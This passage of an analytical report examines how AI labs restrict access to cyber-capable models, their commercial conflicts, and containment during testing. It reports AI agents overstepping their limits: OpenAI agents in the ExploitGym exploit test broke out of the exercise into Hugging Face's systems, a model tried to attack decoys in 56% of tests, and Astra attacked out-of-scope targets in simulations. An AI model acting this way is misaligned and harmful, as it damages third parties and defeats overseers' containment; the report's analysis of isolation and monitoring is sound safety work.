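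The laboratories have a financial interest in these choices because they sell the restricted models, and Axios notes that both companies were considering a stock market listing. They also compete with some of the vendors they vet. Anthropic sells Claude Security, and OpenAI offers Codex Security, a tool for finding and fixing flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026) reported that Codex Security had scanned 30,000 codebases by June, and that automated checks had judged more than 500,000 of its findings fixed. A laboratory could favour its own product by giving it a new model first, or by approving only vendors that pose little competitive threat.

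There is no public evidence that either company has done so. Both have approved large security vendors such as CrowdStrike, and Anthropic's published criteria at least let a rejected applicant see what it failed to show. Selective access also has a safety purpose, so an improper motive would be hard to prove.

A commercial advantage is not in itself a breach of competition law. A vendor that complained of exclusion would generally have to show that the laboratory dominated a market and that its refusal to give access harmed competition. Dominance would be harder to prove if other laboratories offered comparable models. The vendor's case would be stronger if only one laboratory had a model good enough for the work, but that laboratory would then also have the best safety reasons for limiting access.

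RUSI thinks governments may gain power over the laboratories in turn. Giving officials early access may help a laboratory win government contracts, so laboratories have a commercial reason to agree even to voluntary requests. Without a common standard for access, each laboratory negotiates alone and is easier to pressure. A common standard would also help resellers, who would no longer have to meet different requirements for each supplier.

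### Harm before any customer has the model

Access rules restrict customers, but a lab's own agents can cause harm before any customer can use the model. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well models can write exploits. The agents went outside the exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had asked them to, so checking customers' identities or excluding a reseller would not have prevented the break-in.

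OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the attack. This is somewhat reassuring about customers' use, but it also means that the model was more dangerous inside the laboratory than outside it. Laboratories often test models without their usual safeguards to find out what the models can do. The relevant protections during testing are therefore isolating the test machines, restricting their network connections, monitoring the agents and being able to stop them quickly. OpenAI strengthened these protections after the attack.

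OpenAI also built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, with decoy systems that a model could attack instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its commercial safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI designed the test after the attack, and Astra may do better in a situation its developers have anticipated than in a new one. The UK institute's simulations give some reason to doubt the result, because Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment in them.

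Delaying a release does not remove this risk if the laboratory keeps training and testing the model. OpenAI's two-week pause in August did address the risk, because it stopped some of the training.
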